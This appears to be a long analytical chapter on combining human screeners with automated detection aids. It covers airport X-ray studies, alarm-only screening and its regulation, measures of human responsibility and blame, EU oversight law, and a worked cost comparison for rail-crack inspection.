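With packed bags, the automated decision would have doubled the number of bombs found and more than tripled the number of harmless bags searched, from about 35 to 120 per 1,000. The joint d′ would also have risen, so a laxer cutoff doesn't fully explain the improvement. Huegli and colleagues recommended letting passengers leave laptops in their bags, which speeds up the queue, provided that every alarm leads to a search.

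In the table, a bomb counts as found once staff search the bag. But the search is a detection task too, and the experiment tested only the reading of X-ray images. Nearly all the bags that a second screener opens are harmless, so that screener may also stop expecting to find anything.

### Crying wolf

People who have experienced many false alarms may begin to ignore alarms, including true ones, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, studied this effect with 122 screeners who could clear alarms on screen. The screeners worked with one of three simulated explosives detectors. One resembled the machines then in use, another had a stricter cutoff, and the third represented a policy of switching the detector on for only a quarter of bags, chosen by risk.

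CASRA's newsletter gives the rates, from which the d′ values below follow. The last column includes both true and false alarms.

| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Positive predictive value | Alarms on which screeners reported a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As then in use | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 28% |
| Stricter cutoff | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 32% |

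Screeners followed the strict detector's alarms far more often than those of the detector then in use, although both had the same d′. They followed the part-time detector's alarms about as often as those of the detector then in use, although the part-time detector's d′ was less than half as high. How often they followed an alarm therefore tracked its positive predictive value.

This is partly reasonable. A screener who sees a red frame needs to know how likely the alarm is to be true, and d′ doesn't isolate that because it also reflects how informative the absence of an alarm is. An alarm from the strict detector multiplied the odds of an explosive by 12, while one from the detector then in use multiplied them by 4.3. Screeners should lower their own cutoff less after the weaker alarm.

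Some of the difference would have arisen even if screeners had treated both detectors' alarms identically. For example, a screener who confirms 70% of true alarms and 10% of false ones will report a target on 28% of alarms when three in ten are true, and on 40% when half are true. The larger share of alarmed bags that held explosives could therefore account for 12 of the 20 percentage points between the detectors.

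Screeners ignored about half of the true alarms that the detector then in use gave for bare explosives, which is better evidence of a cry-wolf effect. If that detector marked 86% of bare explosives, screener and machine together found at most about 57%, even if screeners noticed every one it left unmarked. The strict detector would find 60% by itself and stop only 5% of harmless bags. So for bare explosives, an airport would do better with the strict detector and no human override than with the laxer one whose alarms screeners can clear.

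Screeners, by contrast, found between 79% and 88% of complete bombs whichever detector they had, including the strict one, which marked only about a fifth of them. An airport that relied on the strict detector alone would miss many bombs that its screeners could have seen.

Huegli and colleagues concluded in 2020 that screeners need clear instructions on how to respond to alarms whenever the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is below 0.5. CASRA's newsletter recommends that screeners send every alarmed bag to secondary search. The value is below 0.5 at almost any airport, because explosives appear in only 1 to 2% of the images a screener sees, even counting planted images and covert tests. At that rate, 4 to 8% of alarms from the detector then in use would be true, and 11 to 20% of those from the strict one. To reach 0.5, a machine with a hit rate of 80% would need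 a false-alarm rate below about 1.6% if explosives appeared in 2% of images, or 0.8% if they appeared in 1%. In 2021, CASRA expected that computed tomography scanners, which build a three-dimensional image, might soon have false-alarm rates below 5%.

### Strict screeners

False alarms may not fully explain why screeners ignore alarms. In the experiment with electronic devices, screeners confirmed fewer true alarms in packed bags than in trays. Huegli and colleagues argue that a packed bag makes a true alarm harder to recognize. But screeners also confirmed a smaller share of the false alarms in packed bags (8%) than in trays (13%). From these averages, d′ on marked images was about 1.3 in both conditions, so screeners seem to have been about equally able to tell true alarms from false ones but to have required more evidence before stopping a packed bag.

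The screeners' cutoffs with and without a red frame also differed little, by only about a tenth to a fifth of the ideal gap, compared with about half in Bartlett and McCarley's dot task. The true gap may be somewhat larger, since some of the reports on unmarked images must have been for guns or knives. How much the screeners said they trusted the aid was not significantly related to how often they followed it, so a campaign to increase their trust may achieve less than an instruction to search.

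A fixed procedure for examining alarms on screen is a possible compromise. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018), in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, concluded that such a procedure could further improve screeners' d′ with three-dimensional images. The procedure would standardize what screeners check, but they could still dismiss a true alarm.

### Which screeners benefit

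An aid helps less when people already find the targets easily. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students on greyscale images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group had an aid and could choose whether it framed the suspicious object, framed the whole bag or stayed off. The aid responded to every image with a target, but it sometimes framed the wrong object or raised an alarm on a harmless bag.

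| Group | d′ without the aid | d′ with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Certified screeners | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| Students | 1.15 | 1.49 |

The students gained clearly, but still did much worse than the professionals. Each group had only 15 people, so the difference for the professionals could be anything from a loss of about 0.2 to a gain of about 0.3. The evidence that students gained more than professionals is borderline (p = 0.06).

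The aid did lead the professionals to use a laxer cutoff. Their published scores imply that the hit rate rose from about 76% to 84% and the false-alarm rate from 6% to 9%. The paper's discussion describes a shift in the opposite direction, which contradicts its own results. Three of the 15 professionals with the aid never switched it on.

The aid never missed a target, but participants weren't told this. If they had known, they could have correctly cleared every bag that didn't trigger an alarm. Instead, the professionals who used the aid wrongly reported a target in about 4% of those bags, and the students in about 12%. Real aids do miss targets, so the experiment can't show how professionals would cope when that happens.

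Together with Hättenschwiler and colleagues' result for bare explosives, this suggests that an airport should choose an aid based on what its own screeners miss. For example, an aid that marks guns may be of little help to screeners who already spot them.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated a subway checkpoint where students looked for knives, guns, scissors and cutters. Three groups of six worked with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. With simple alarms, the joint sensitivity (d′) of students and aid exceeded that of the aid alone by about 70% for the 70% aid, 41% for the 80% aid and 11% for the 90% aid, so people added less as the aid got better. When the alarms showed four levels of confidence, students with the 90% aid had a d′ of 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56.

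Groups of six are too small to show that graded alarms are harmful. Zhou also excluded a student for being less accurate than the aid, reasoning that he must have misunderstood or ignored the instructions. Such an experiment should measure whether people do worse than the aid, so excluding him makes people's contribution look larger than it may have been. No one worked without an aid, so the gains may mostly reflect students who were already good at finding these objects.

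### Material, shape and everything else

Explosives have no fixed shape, so explosives detectors look for suspicious material. Guns and knives have characteristic shapes, so developers have trained image-recognition software to find them. The industry calls this automated prohibited items detection, or APIDS. Screeners still look for objects that neither machine covers. They also look for complete bombs, because a person may notice the wires and detonator when the explosives detector misses the charge.

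European law already treats the two kinds of software as complementary. Under rules that have applied since April 2023, airports may use prohibited-item software on things carried by people other than passengers, but only in combination with an explosives detection system (European Commission, 2023). If the screener can't tell whether an item contains something forbidden, it must be rejected or screened again.

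Splitting the targets between screener and detector doesn't stop one search from interfering with the other. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, examined what happens when an explosives detector draws a frame around a harmless object in a bag that also holds a gun or a knife. The 99 professional screeners whose results they analysed all knew this could happen, but they still missed more knives when it did. The frame probably drew their attention to the wrong part of the image, and after dismissing it they may have searched the rest less carefully.

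In the group with the most misplaced frames, half of the knives appeared in an image that also had a misplaced frame. At a checkpoint, that share would be close to the detector's ordinary false-alarm rate, so the total effect should be much smaller. If every alarm automatically sent the bag to be searched, a misplaced frame would help, because staff might find the knife during the search. Huegli and colleagues recommend either automating the decision in this way or giving screeners clear instructions.

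### Viewing only the alarms

If software checks for explosives, guns and knives, an airport may ask whether anyone needs to look at the bags it clears. Smiths Detection (2026), a scanner manufacturer, announced in April that its iCMORE software allows "true alarm-only viewing", in which operators skip routine image review and deal only with bags the software flags. This goes further than automating the decision on explosives alarms, where the machine's alarm is final but a person still checks the bags it clears.

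The commercial appeal of automation is that airports could handle more passengers with fewer staff. Passenger Terminal Today's *SeeTrue receives certification for its automated prohibited items detection software* quotes this claim about a competing product, SeeTrue. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport was more cautious, saying that its own project with the technology company Pangiam could support employees and speed up the process.

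The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of European states, describes how it evaluates equipment in *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*. Participating laboratories test equipment against common standards, and national authorities use the results when they decide whether to approve it. ECAC states that its evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification. Smiths Detection nevertheless says that ECAC has certified its software, and SeeTrue (2026) made the same claim for its product in January.

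In its list of 28 July, ECAC (2026) names two prohibited-item software systems that met standard 1 in testing. SeeTrue's runs on scanners from Analogic and Rapiscan, and Smiths Detection's runs on its own scanner. National authorities receive more information, but the public list contains no hit rates or false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't calculate how the software compares with a screener.

ECAC says that equipment passing its tests is automatically eligible for the "EU Stamp", the European Union's own mark of approval. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) makes the mark conditional on the Commission validating a member state's evidence that the equipment meets the standards. Countries can also add their own requirements. Bielby (2024) reported in *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection’s automated detection algorithm* that the Dutch approval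 came in October 2024. According to Passenger Terminal Today, the software had to meet additional Dutch detection requirements as well as the EU standard.

### What a regulator must know

A regulator needs to know the software's hit rate for each kind of target in ordinary packed bags before permitting alarm-only screening. If nobody views the bags the software clears, the checkpoint can't find more targets than the software flags. In Zhou's experiment, one version of the aid hid the images it considered safe. At 90% accuracy it would have hidden about two thirds of the images, along with one in ten of the forbidden items. The students using the 90% aid rated this version highest for trust, but Zhou analysed only their trust in it, not how well they detected targets with it.

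The regulator should also know how many targets the software would clear but screeners now find. In the experiment with electronic devices, the explosives detector alone found 75% of the bombs. Screeners who checked the unmarked images would have raised this to 80% in packed bags and 85% in trays, but they would have had to view every image. Newer software may leave fewer targets for people to find, but that has to be measured on the same bags.

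Whether screeners may clear an alarm matters even more. If screeners in that experiment had seen only the marked images and been free to clear them, they would have found about 35% of the bombs in packed bags and stopped fewer than 1% of the harmless bags. The joint d′ would still have been about 2.0, no worse than the detector's, but the cutoff for stopping a bag would have been so strict that most of the bombs got through. Smiths Detection's announcement leaves open whether an operator may clear an alarm on screen. A regulator that permits alarm-only viewing should set an explicit rule on this, and the evidence on explosives favours searching every alarmed bag.

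That makes the combined false-alarm rate important. An explosives detector and prohibited-item software that each stop 5% of harmless bags could together stop nearly 10%. Simulations cited by CASRA suggest a checkpoint can handle only about half that without extra staff. If queues grew long, managers might relax the search or go back to letting screeners clear alarms.

Smiths Detection says that its software flags "defined prohibited items", so a regulator also has to compare that definition with everything passengers may not carry, including less familiar objects such as self-defence sprays and electric shock devices. A screener who views every image might notice an odd object that is not on any list, but under alarm-only screening nobody would see it unless it set off an alarm for some other reason.

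ECAC's results are also valid only for the configuration the laboratories tested. Its list specifies the scanner, the algorithm version and even the tray models. ECAC has already accepted that one change to the Smiths Detection system does not affect detection. National authorities need a rule for which later changes require a new test, because a software update could alter the hit rate on the same day at every checkpoint that uses it.

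Finally, routine tests would have to change. Projecting a threat image onto a screener's monitor tests only the screener. If software clears most bags, testers have to send real or simulated weapons and explosives through the scanner to test the checkpoint.

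## Who answers for a missed detection

Organisations often keep a person in a detection task so that somebody can answer for the result. This is awkward when the automated aid is much better than the person, because the person detects the most signals by following it nearly every time, and then has little influence on which signals the organisation misses. If they rely more on their own judgement, they influence the result more but usually make it worse.

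### Measuring the person's contribution

Douer and Meyer designed their responsibility model to measure causal contribution, the extent to which the person's own judgement determines what happens. Their example was a weapon that selects targets and asks an operator for approval, but the model fits any aid that advises a person. The measure depends on how well an outsider who sees only the aid's output could predict what the person will do. The person has added nothing of their own if the outsider would always be right, and has determined everything if the output wouldn't help with the prediction at all.

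In symbols,

causal contribution = H(X|Y) / H(X),

where X is the person's action and Y is the aid's output. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For an action that a person takes with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This equals 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when the action is certain. H(X|Y) is how uncertain the outsider still is, on average, about the person's action after learning the aid's answer.

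In the running example, the person has a d′ of 1 and the aid a d′ of 2. If half of the cases hold a signal, the person reports a signal in half of all cases, so H(X) is 1 bit. A person who makes ideal use of the aid reports a signal 96.8% of the time after an alarm and 3.2% of the time after silence. The remaining uncertainty about the person's report is 0.20 bits in both situations, so the person's contribution is 0.20 divided by 1, or 20%.

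| Aid's d′ | How the person (d′ = 1) uses it | Final answers that differ from the aid's | Causal contribution | Signals missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ideally | 18% | 69% | 258 |
| 2 | Ideally | 3% | 20% | 152 |
| 3 | Ideally | 0.2% | 2% | 67 |
| 2 | Half the ideal shift | 14% | 57% | 177 |
| 2 | Ignores it | 37% | 95% | 309 |

The person's contribution falls as the aid improves because a better aid's answer moves the person's ideal cutoffs further apart, so their own evidence is seldom strong enough to justify overruling the aid. Douer and Meyer prove that the contribution always falls if the person is rational and weighs errors the same way as the aid's designers. In their example, it drops below 20% once the aid's d′ is more than twice the person's and is close to zero at three times.

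They conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be futile, because the human may have hardly any effect. But a high human contribution isn't a sensible target either. In the table, getting the person to use the aid badly would raise their contribution from 20% to 57%, but the organisation would miss 25 more signals in every 1,000.

### Blame in a dairy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a sensor shows that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the sensors wrongly shows that a container is empty, and flushing it ruins the milk. An operator who doubts an alert can climb up to the container and look inside, which takes 15 minutes.

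About 99.975% of the alerts are true. The operators thought they could tell from memory whether a container was empty nine times out of ten. Even when their memory contradicts an alert, the alert is true 99.8% of the time. At the factory's prices, checking would then cost an average of 748 shekels in lost production, and flushing 11 shekels in ruined milk. A rational operator therefore always flushes, and their causal contribution is zero.

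The researchers described three incidents to five people at the factory and asked how responsible the operator was in each. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The factory's actual operator thought the operator in the incident had little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker held him mostly or entirely responsible. In another incident, the operator delayed acting on a true alert because he doubted it and went to check. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker held him responsible for that delay too.

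Five opinions are anecdotal, as the researchers say, and the managers may have had a point about the milk. The supervisor in that story had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full one usually lasts four hours. Given the study's costs, checking is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%. Reaching that threshold takes evidence of roughly 600 to 1 against the alert, and knowing that the container had just been filled might well be strong enough. The operator could have called the supervisor to find out, an option the calculation leaves out.

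### Predicted, actual and felt contribution

When people don't use an aid ideally, they will contribute more or less than the model predicts. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested this with 60 students who played factory inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether a product was faulty. The task was hard for half of them (d′ = 1) and easier for the rest (d′ = 2.3). Each student worked with a weak aid and a good one.

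| Person's d′ | Aid's d′ | Predicted contribution | Actual contribution | Best possible joint d′ | Actual joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The model predicted the contributions fairly well except when the aid was much better than the person. In that case, the students contributed almost four times as much as they should have, and the pair did worse than the aid alone. An organisation would most like its staff to defer to the aid in this situation.

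The students had a reasonable idea of how much they were contributing. On a scale from 1 to 7, those with the hard task rated their contribution at 2.5 with the good aid and 4.3 with the weak one. But their ratings depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on what they had done with it. An inspector's account of who made a decision may therefore depend mostly on how good the inspector thinks the aid is.

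A second experiment, with 30 students and the hard task, compared two aids with the same d′ of 2.3 but different cutoffs. One aid's cutoff matched how the students weighed errors. The other's gave so much weight to misses that the aid flagged 65% of the good products. The students' contribution was 43% with the first aid and 85% with the second, compared with the model's predictions of 12% and 73%. People take over more of the decision when an aid's cutoff doesn't suit their interests. Holding someone to account for misses changes those interests, so it may also change how they use the aid.

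It is less clear whether people judge others more harshly than themselves. Douer and colleagues cite the experiments with students as evidence that they do, but Douer and Meyer report that students' ratings of another person's responsibility followed the same pattern as ratings of their own. Although the ratings for the other person were higher, the questions were worded differently, so the levels aren't comparable. The students also had experience of the task, unlike the dairy's finance chief.

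### Judging a single miss

After a trader at the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion in 2011, the chief executive resigned, partly because the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk system. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) ask whether that was fair, given how many false warnings such systems produce. They propose two measures for single events, since an average over many cases can't show whether someone should lose their job over one of them.

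The first measure estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. It compares the probability that a signal was present given the aid's output alone, the person's evidence alone, and both together. The closer the combined probability is to the one based on the person's evidence, the larger the person's share. The second measure rates how reasonable the action was by comparing its expected value at the time with that of the best available action.

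In their example, the aid has a d′ of 2, the person has a d′ of 1.5, and one case in five holds a signal. The aid raises an alarm, which by itself implies a 72% chance of a signal. But the person sees evidence that the case is harmless, which by itself implies a 1% chance. Combined, the two give an 8% chance, so the person rejects the alarm and misses a real signal. The person supplied 79% of the information by the first measure, and the decision was 100% reasonable by the second, despite the miss.

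The second measure is useful for ranking actions, but its exact values are arbitrary. It is the ratio of the exponentials of the two expected values, so it depends on the units. If an investigator stated the same costs in a currency worth a tenth as much, an action that scored 78% would score about 8%. Both measures also require the investigator to know what evidence the person had. Others can examine the image a radiologist saw, but they cannot recover exactly how suspicious it looked to the radiologist, especially once they know where the tumour was.

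### Influence is not the same as duty

Douer and Meyer's measure assigns a causal contribution of zero both to a screener who copies the machine without looking at the bags and to one who studies every bag and rightly finds no reason to disagree, although only the first has neglected their duty. Douer and Meyer present the measure as one input to legal and moral judgement, and it would be a mistake to read it as a share of the blame.

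The measure also does not count the person's agreement with the aid as a contribution. Suppose a person and an aid both have a d′ of 4 and the person never looks at the aid's output. Because both are nearly always right, most of the person's answers can be predicted from the aid's, and the person's contribution comes to only 26%. The aid's contribution would also be 26% by the same formula. A low figure can therefore mean that either detector alone would have been enough, rather than that the person did nothing.

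A person who rarely overrules an aid may still be valuable for the few occasions when they do. Someone who overrules it once in 10,000 cases has a contribution score below 0.2%, even if doing so prevented a catastrophe. When signals are rare, nearly all of the score comes from harmless cases, so it is little help in assessing misses.

Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) argue in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* that a user can't pass all responsibility to the designer. Designers have to work from rules and regularities, but the user has practical knowledge of exceptions and borderline cases that nobody can write down in full. They also warn that dividing responsibility leaves some cases with nobody responsible for them, because each side assumes the other has covered them.

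Yet the rare case justifies keeping a person only if that person would notice it. The breast X-ray readers who had an aid often overlooked the cancers it hadn't marked. An organisation that uses this argument has to test people on the failures it expects them to catch.

### Moral crumple zones and humanwashing

M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Douer and Meyer use the term for operators whom designers keep in place for unexpected events that the operators may be unable to handle. The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe was in a similar position, although she was also looking away from the road.

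In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether the public would blame such a person. They gave each of 250 people one of five stories about a car that drove itself for a long time, then suddenly signalled the driver to take over and crashed. The driver was either paying attention, distracted by the car's entertainment system or lost in thought. On a 100-point scale, people rated the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than its manufacturer.

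Participants realised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they didn't shift any blame to the car or its maker as a result. They gave about as much blame to a driver whose mind had wandered as to one who had chosen to look for a podcast. The researchers asked about responsibility in general, so some participants may have been thinking of the driver's duty to watch the road. Even so, the attentive driver also got most of the blame.

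Earlier studies cited by Beckers and colleagues found that people blame the car or its maker more if the driver cannot override the automation. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* similarly reports that people judged a supervisor more responsible and more deserving of punishment when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous, and judged the other parties who might be liable less so. Giving a person an override button may therefore shield a manufacturer from blame, even if the person could not have used it in time.

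Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for an organisation's mention of a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe. They trace the phrase "human in the loop" to remotely controlled robots, whose operators received sensor readings and sent back commands. Most decision systems have no such return path, so readers can't tell from the phrase what the person sees or can change. They also cite Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Wilson and colleagues test claims of human oversight by asking what effect the person has and whether anyone has evidence of it.

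### Why keep someone answerable

Someone should still answer for the result, because a patient or passenger harmed by a wrong decision needs a person who can explain it and change it. Bellenguez and colleagues define responsibility as having to answer for a decision by justifying it, amending it or bearing the consequences, and argue that an algorithm can do none of these. It also seems plausible that people would accept an aid's mistakes more readily if a person answered for them, but studies of whom people blame don't show whether they would.

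Someone also has to notice when an aid stops working or its scores shift, as the scores of Google's breast-screening AI did in Britain. A person who judges one case at a time will struggle to spot either problem, because most individual results still look normal. Someone who tracks the alarm rate and follows up later cancers is more likely to notice.

Making people answerable doesn't ensure that they look carefully. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, distinguishes the duty to do a task from the duty to explain and justify the result. It notes that people can feel less responsible for a task they share with an automated system. But feeling responsible may not be enough, since the people who checked circuit boards after a robot felt responsible and still missed more defects.

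These reasons support making someone answerable, but not necessarily the person who looks at each case. The head of a screening programme can explain why it uses a certain cutoff, hear complaints and stop the system if its results change. A radiologist who has only a few seconds for each low-risk image may not be able to do any of these things.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk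 systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

People usually rely too little on good aids, so the warning about automation bias suits weak aids better. Training that only warns overseers against trusting the aid could therefore increase missed detections. A provider could meet the requirement more usefully by telling overseers how often the aid is right when they disagree with it.

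Other European rules give organisations an incentive to add a person who does very little. The EU's data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a human. Wilson and colleagues point to a similar incentive in the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. The EU has since withdrawn the proposal.

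Under comparative responsibility, a doctrine that Douer and Meyer describe, courts divide damages among the parties according to how much each contributed to the harm. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, decided in August 2025, a federal jury in Florida considered a crash in which a Tesla ran through a junction and killed a woman beside a parked car. The car was on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to watch the road, and the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to him and 33% to Tesla, which said it would appeal. The jury was judging what each party ought to have done, not how much information each supplied. Still, the verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held partly at fault even when the driver was obviously inattentive.

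Courts generally judge a doctor accused of negligence by whether they acted as a competent colleague would have. A doctor who follows an aid that misses a tumour can therefore still be found negligent, and one who overrules a correct alarm is not necessarily negligent. In practice, the two errors look different afterwards because an overruled alarm leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can show to a court. Patients whom the doctor spared a needless biopsy by overruling a false alarm have no reason to sue.

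A doctor who fears this will use a lower cutoff than the hospital would choose. Suppose the person in the running example treats a miss as five times as bad as the organisation does, but otherwise uses the aid ideally. Misses fall from 152 to 52 per 1,000 signals, and false alarms rise from 152 to 401 per 1,000 harmless cases. The joint d′ drops to 1.87, which is below the aid's own d′. If the organisation accepted that many false alarms, it could lower the aid's cutoff, use the aid alone, and miss only 40 signals per 1,000. Putting pressure on individuals is therefore a poor way to reduce misses when the aid is the better detector.

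### Matching power to answerability

Douer and Meyer warn against giving an operator a duty without the authority to carry it out, and Beckers and colleagues argue that people's responsibility shouldn't exceed their ability to control the outcome. So someone who must answer for individual detections needs the authority to overrule the aid, information the aid lacks, and enough time to use it. A screener who has 15 seconds and sees the same X-ray image as the aid has, at most, the authority to overrule it.

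An organisation can satisfy this rule by giving the person more power or by asking them to answer for less. More power makes sense where the person knows something the aid doesn't, such as a patient's history. Otherwise it tends to make detection worse, because people with more freedom to overrule a better detector will overrule it too often.

Where the aid should decide, the people who chose it, set its cutoff and monitor its errors should answer for its misses. At a checkpoint where every alarm leads to a search, the screener would be responsible for sending marked bags to be searched and examining the rest properly. The airport and its regulator would answer for bombs the machine was unlikely to find, because they have the test results and can change the cutoff or replace the machine.

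The conflict remains where a law or a professional body requires an individual to decide every case. The organisation can then reduce the number of missed detections by telling that person how accurate the aid is, giving them feedback and promising not to punish them for following it reasonably. It should also estimate how many detections are missed because of the requirement, and whoever imposes the requirement should have to justify that number.

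## Making the decision and testing it

After measuring the person and the aid, a designer still has to choose an arrangement, write rules for it and find out whether it works. There are eight steps, each with a question to settle:

1. List the targets separately. Is either detector much better at some of them?
2. State the costs. How many false alarms would the organisation accept to prevent one miss?
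3. Compare the detectors. What is the d′ of each on the same cases, and how often do both fail together?
4. Pick candidate arrangements. Which of them could beat the better detector alone?
5. Set the aid's cutoff for each candidate. How much evidence should the aid require in that arrangement?
6. Write down who may overrule whom. How strong must the evidence be?
7. Test. Does the arrangement beat the better detector alone when real people use it?
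8. Monitor. Is that still true after a year, or after an update?

The cutoff is set after the arrangement is chosen because the same aid needs different settings for different jobs. Since the rules change what people do, they are settled before the test.

### A worked case: cracks in rails

Suppose a railway photographs its rails to find cracks, and one photograph in 200 shows a crack. The photographs also show missing bolts. The railway should do a separate calculation for bolts, because the aid may be better than the inspectors at finding one defect and worse at finding the other.

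A false alarm sends a crew to an undamaged rail. A missed crack could derail a train, but the next inspection will probably catch it first. Allowing for this, the railway estimates that a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms on average. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, likewise treats the chance that later checks will catch an error as one factor in deciding whether a device performs well enough. Managers who would rather not estimate the cost of a miss directly can calculate what the aid's cutoff implies. If the manufacturer delivers this aid with a cutoff midway between the two distributions, a railway that keeps the setting is acting as if a miss cost as much as 199 false alarms.

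Inspectors' time costs money too. Assume that viewing 50 photographs costs as much as one false alarm. For every 10,000 photographs, 50 of them with a crack, the total cost, measured in false alarms, is

5,000 × miss rate + 9,950 × false-alarm rate + photographs viewed / 50.

In a test on the same photographs, the inspectors have a d′ of 1.5 and the aid a d′ of 2, and their errors are independent. β is 199/100, or 1.99, so the aid's best cutoff when it works alone is ln 1.99 / 2, or 0.34. At that setting it finds 74% of the cracks and raises an alarm on 8.9% of the sound rails.

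| Arrangement | Cracks missed, of 50 | False alarms | Photographs viewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 19.3 | 1,128 | 10,000 | 3,260 |
| Aid alone | 12.8 | 890 | 0 | 2,170 |
| Advice, ideal use | 10.7 | 698 | 10,000 | 1,970 |
| Advice, half the ideal shift | 13.0 | 739 | 10,000 | 2,240 |
| Split by the aid's score | 9.4 | 718 | 2,083 | 1,700 |

(Total costs are rounded to the nearest ten.)

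If a photograph has a probability π of showing a crack, clearing it costs 100π on average and reporting it costs 1 − π. An inspector with a cutoff midway between the distributions misjudges 22.7% of cracks and 22.7% of sound rails, so the inspector's decision costs 0.227 × (100π + 1 − π) on average. Leaving aside the small cost of looking, this is lower than the cost of either of the aid's answers when π is between about 0.3% and 3.3%. The aid therefore clears the photographs below that range, sends a crew for those above it, and gives the inspectors the 21% in between. Nearly all of these "doubtful" photographs show sound rails, because misses are so costly that even a 4% chance of a crack is enough to send a crew without asking an inspector.

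In the advice arrangement, retuning the aid's cutoff would save only about 10. Retuning would save more if inspectors reviewed only the aid's alarms and could cancel them. Even with ideal inspectors, that arrangement would cost 1,980 with the aid at its original setting and 1,890 at a laxer one, where the aid finds 84% of the cracks and raises false alarms on 16% of the sound rails.

Inspectors should cancel an alarm only if they think the chance of a crack is below 1 in 101, because cancelling a false alarm saves 1 and cancelling a true one costs 100. If they reviewed the original aid's alarms by the standard they use when working alone, the railway would miss 27 of the 50 cracks. Wiczorek and Meyer advise designers to assign responsibilities explicitly, and suggest letting the aid act when its result is certain and involving the person only when it isn't. Under the split, the inspector's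 answer is final for photographs in the middle range, and the aid's is final for the rest.

### What would reverse the choice

The split is the cheapest arrangement in the table, but using the aid alone becomes cheaper if inspectors' d′ falls below about 0.8 on the photographs that the aid scores in the middle range. The railway should therefore test inspectors on a few thousand of these photographs before adopting the split.

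Having the aid advise inspectors costs less than using the aid alone only if inspectors shift their cutoffs by at least 56% of the ideal amount. Participants in the dot task shifted theirs by about half the ideal amount, so the railway should expect advice to cost slightly more than the aid alone.

A new kind of crack could also change the ranking. Suppose a new grade of steel develops cracks that the aid scores like sound rails but that inspectors see as easily as any others. The aid alone would find 9% of these cracks, the split would find 19%, and inspectors who receive the aid's advice but make only half the ideal shift would find 48%. If these cracks made up more than about 3.5% of all cracks, giving those inspectors the advice would cost less than using the aid alone. They would have to make up about 29% before it cost less than the split.

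### Reasons to keep a person anyway

An organisation can treat the cost of keeping a person as insurance against failures that the test didn't include. For the railway, advice with half the ideal shift costs about 70 more per 10,000 photographs than the aid alone. That could be a reasonable price, since it is less than the cost of one missed crack.

New kinds of target are one such failure. Deliberate evasion is worse, because an attacker will look for whatever the aid overlooks. IMDRF lists evasion among the threats to AI models and recommends red teaming, in which testers search for a model's weaknesses. Someone who finds a way to pack a weapon so that one copy of the software misses it can use the same method at every checkpoint running that version. Screeners also have blind spots, but these differ from person to person, and an attacker can't privately test a bag beforehand on the screener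 who will be on duty.

The aid may also fail completely. Under the railway's split, inspectors view about 2,100 of every 10,000 photographs. If the aid fails, they must view all of them, and the total cost rises to 3,260 even if they have lost none of their skill. An organisation has to keep more trained people available if it can't wait long. A railway can postpone an inspection or slow its trains for a few days, but an airport has passengers waiting, and in a car at speed there is no time to find a replacement.

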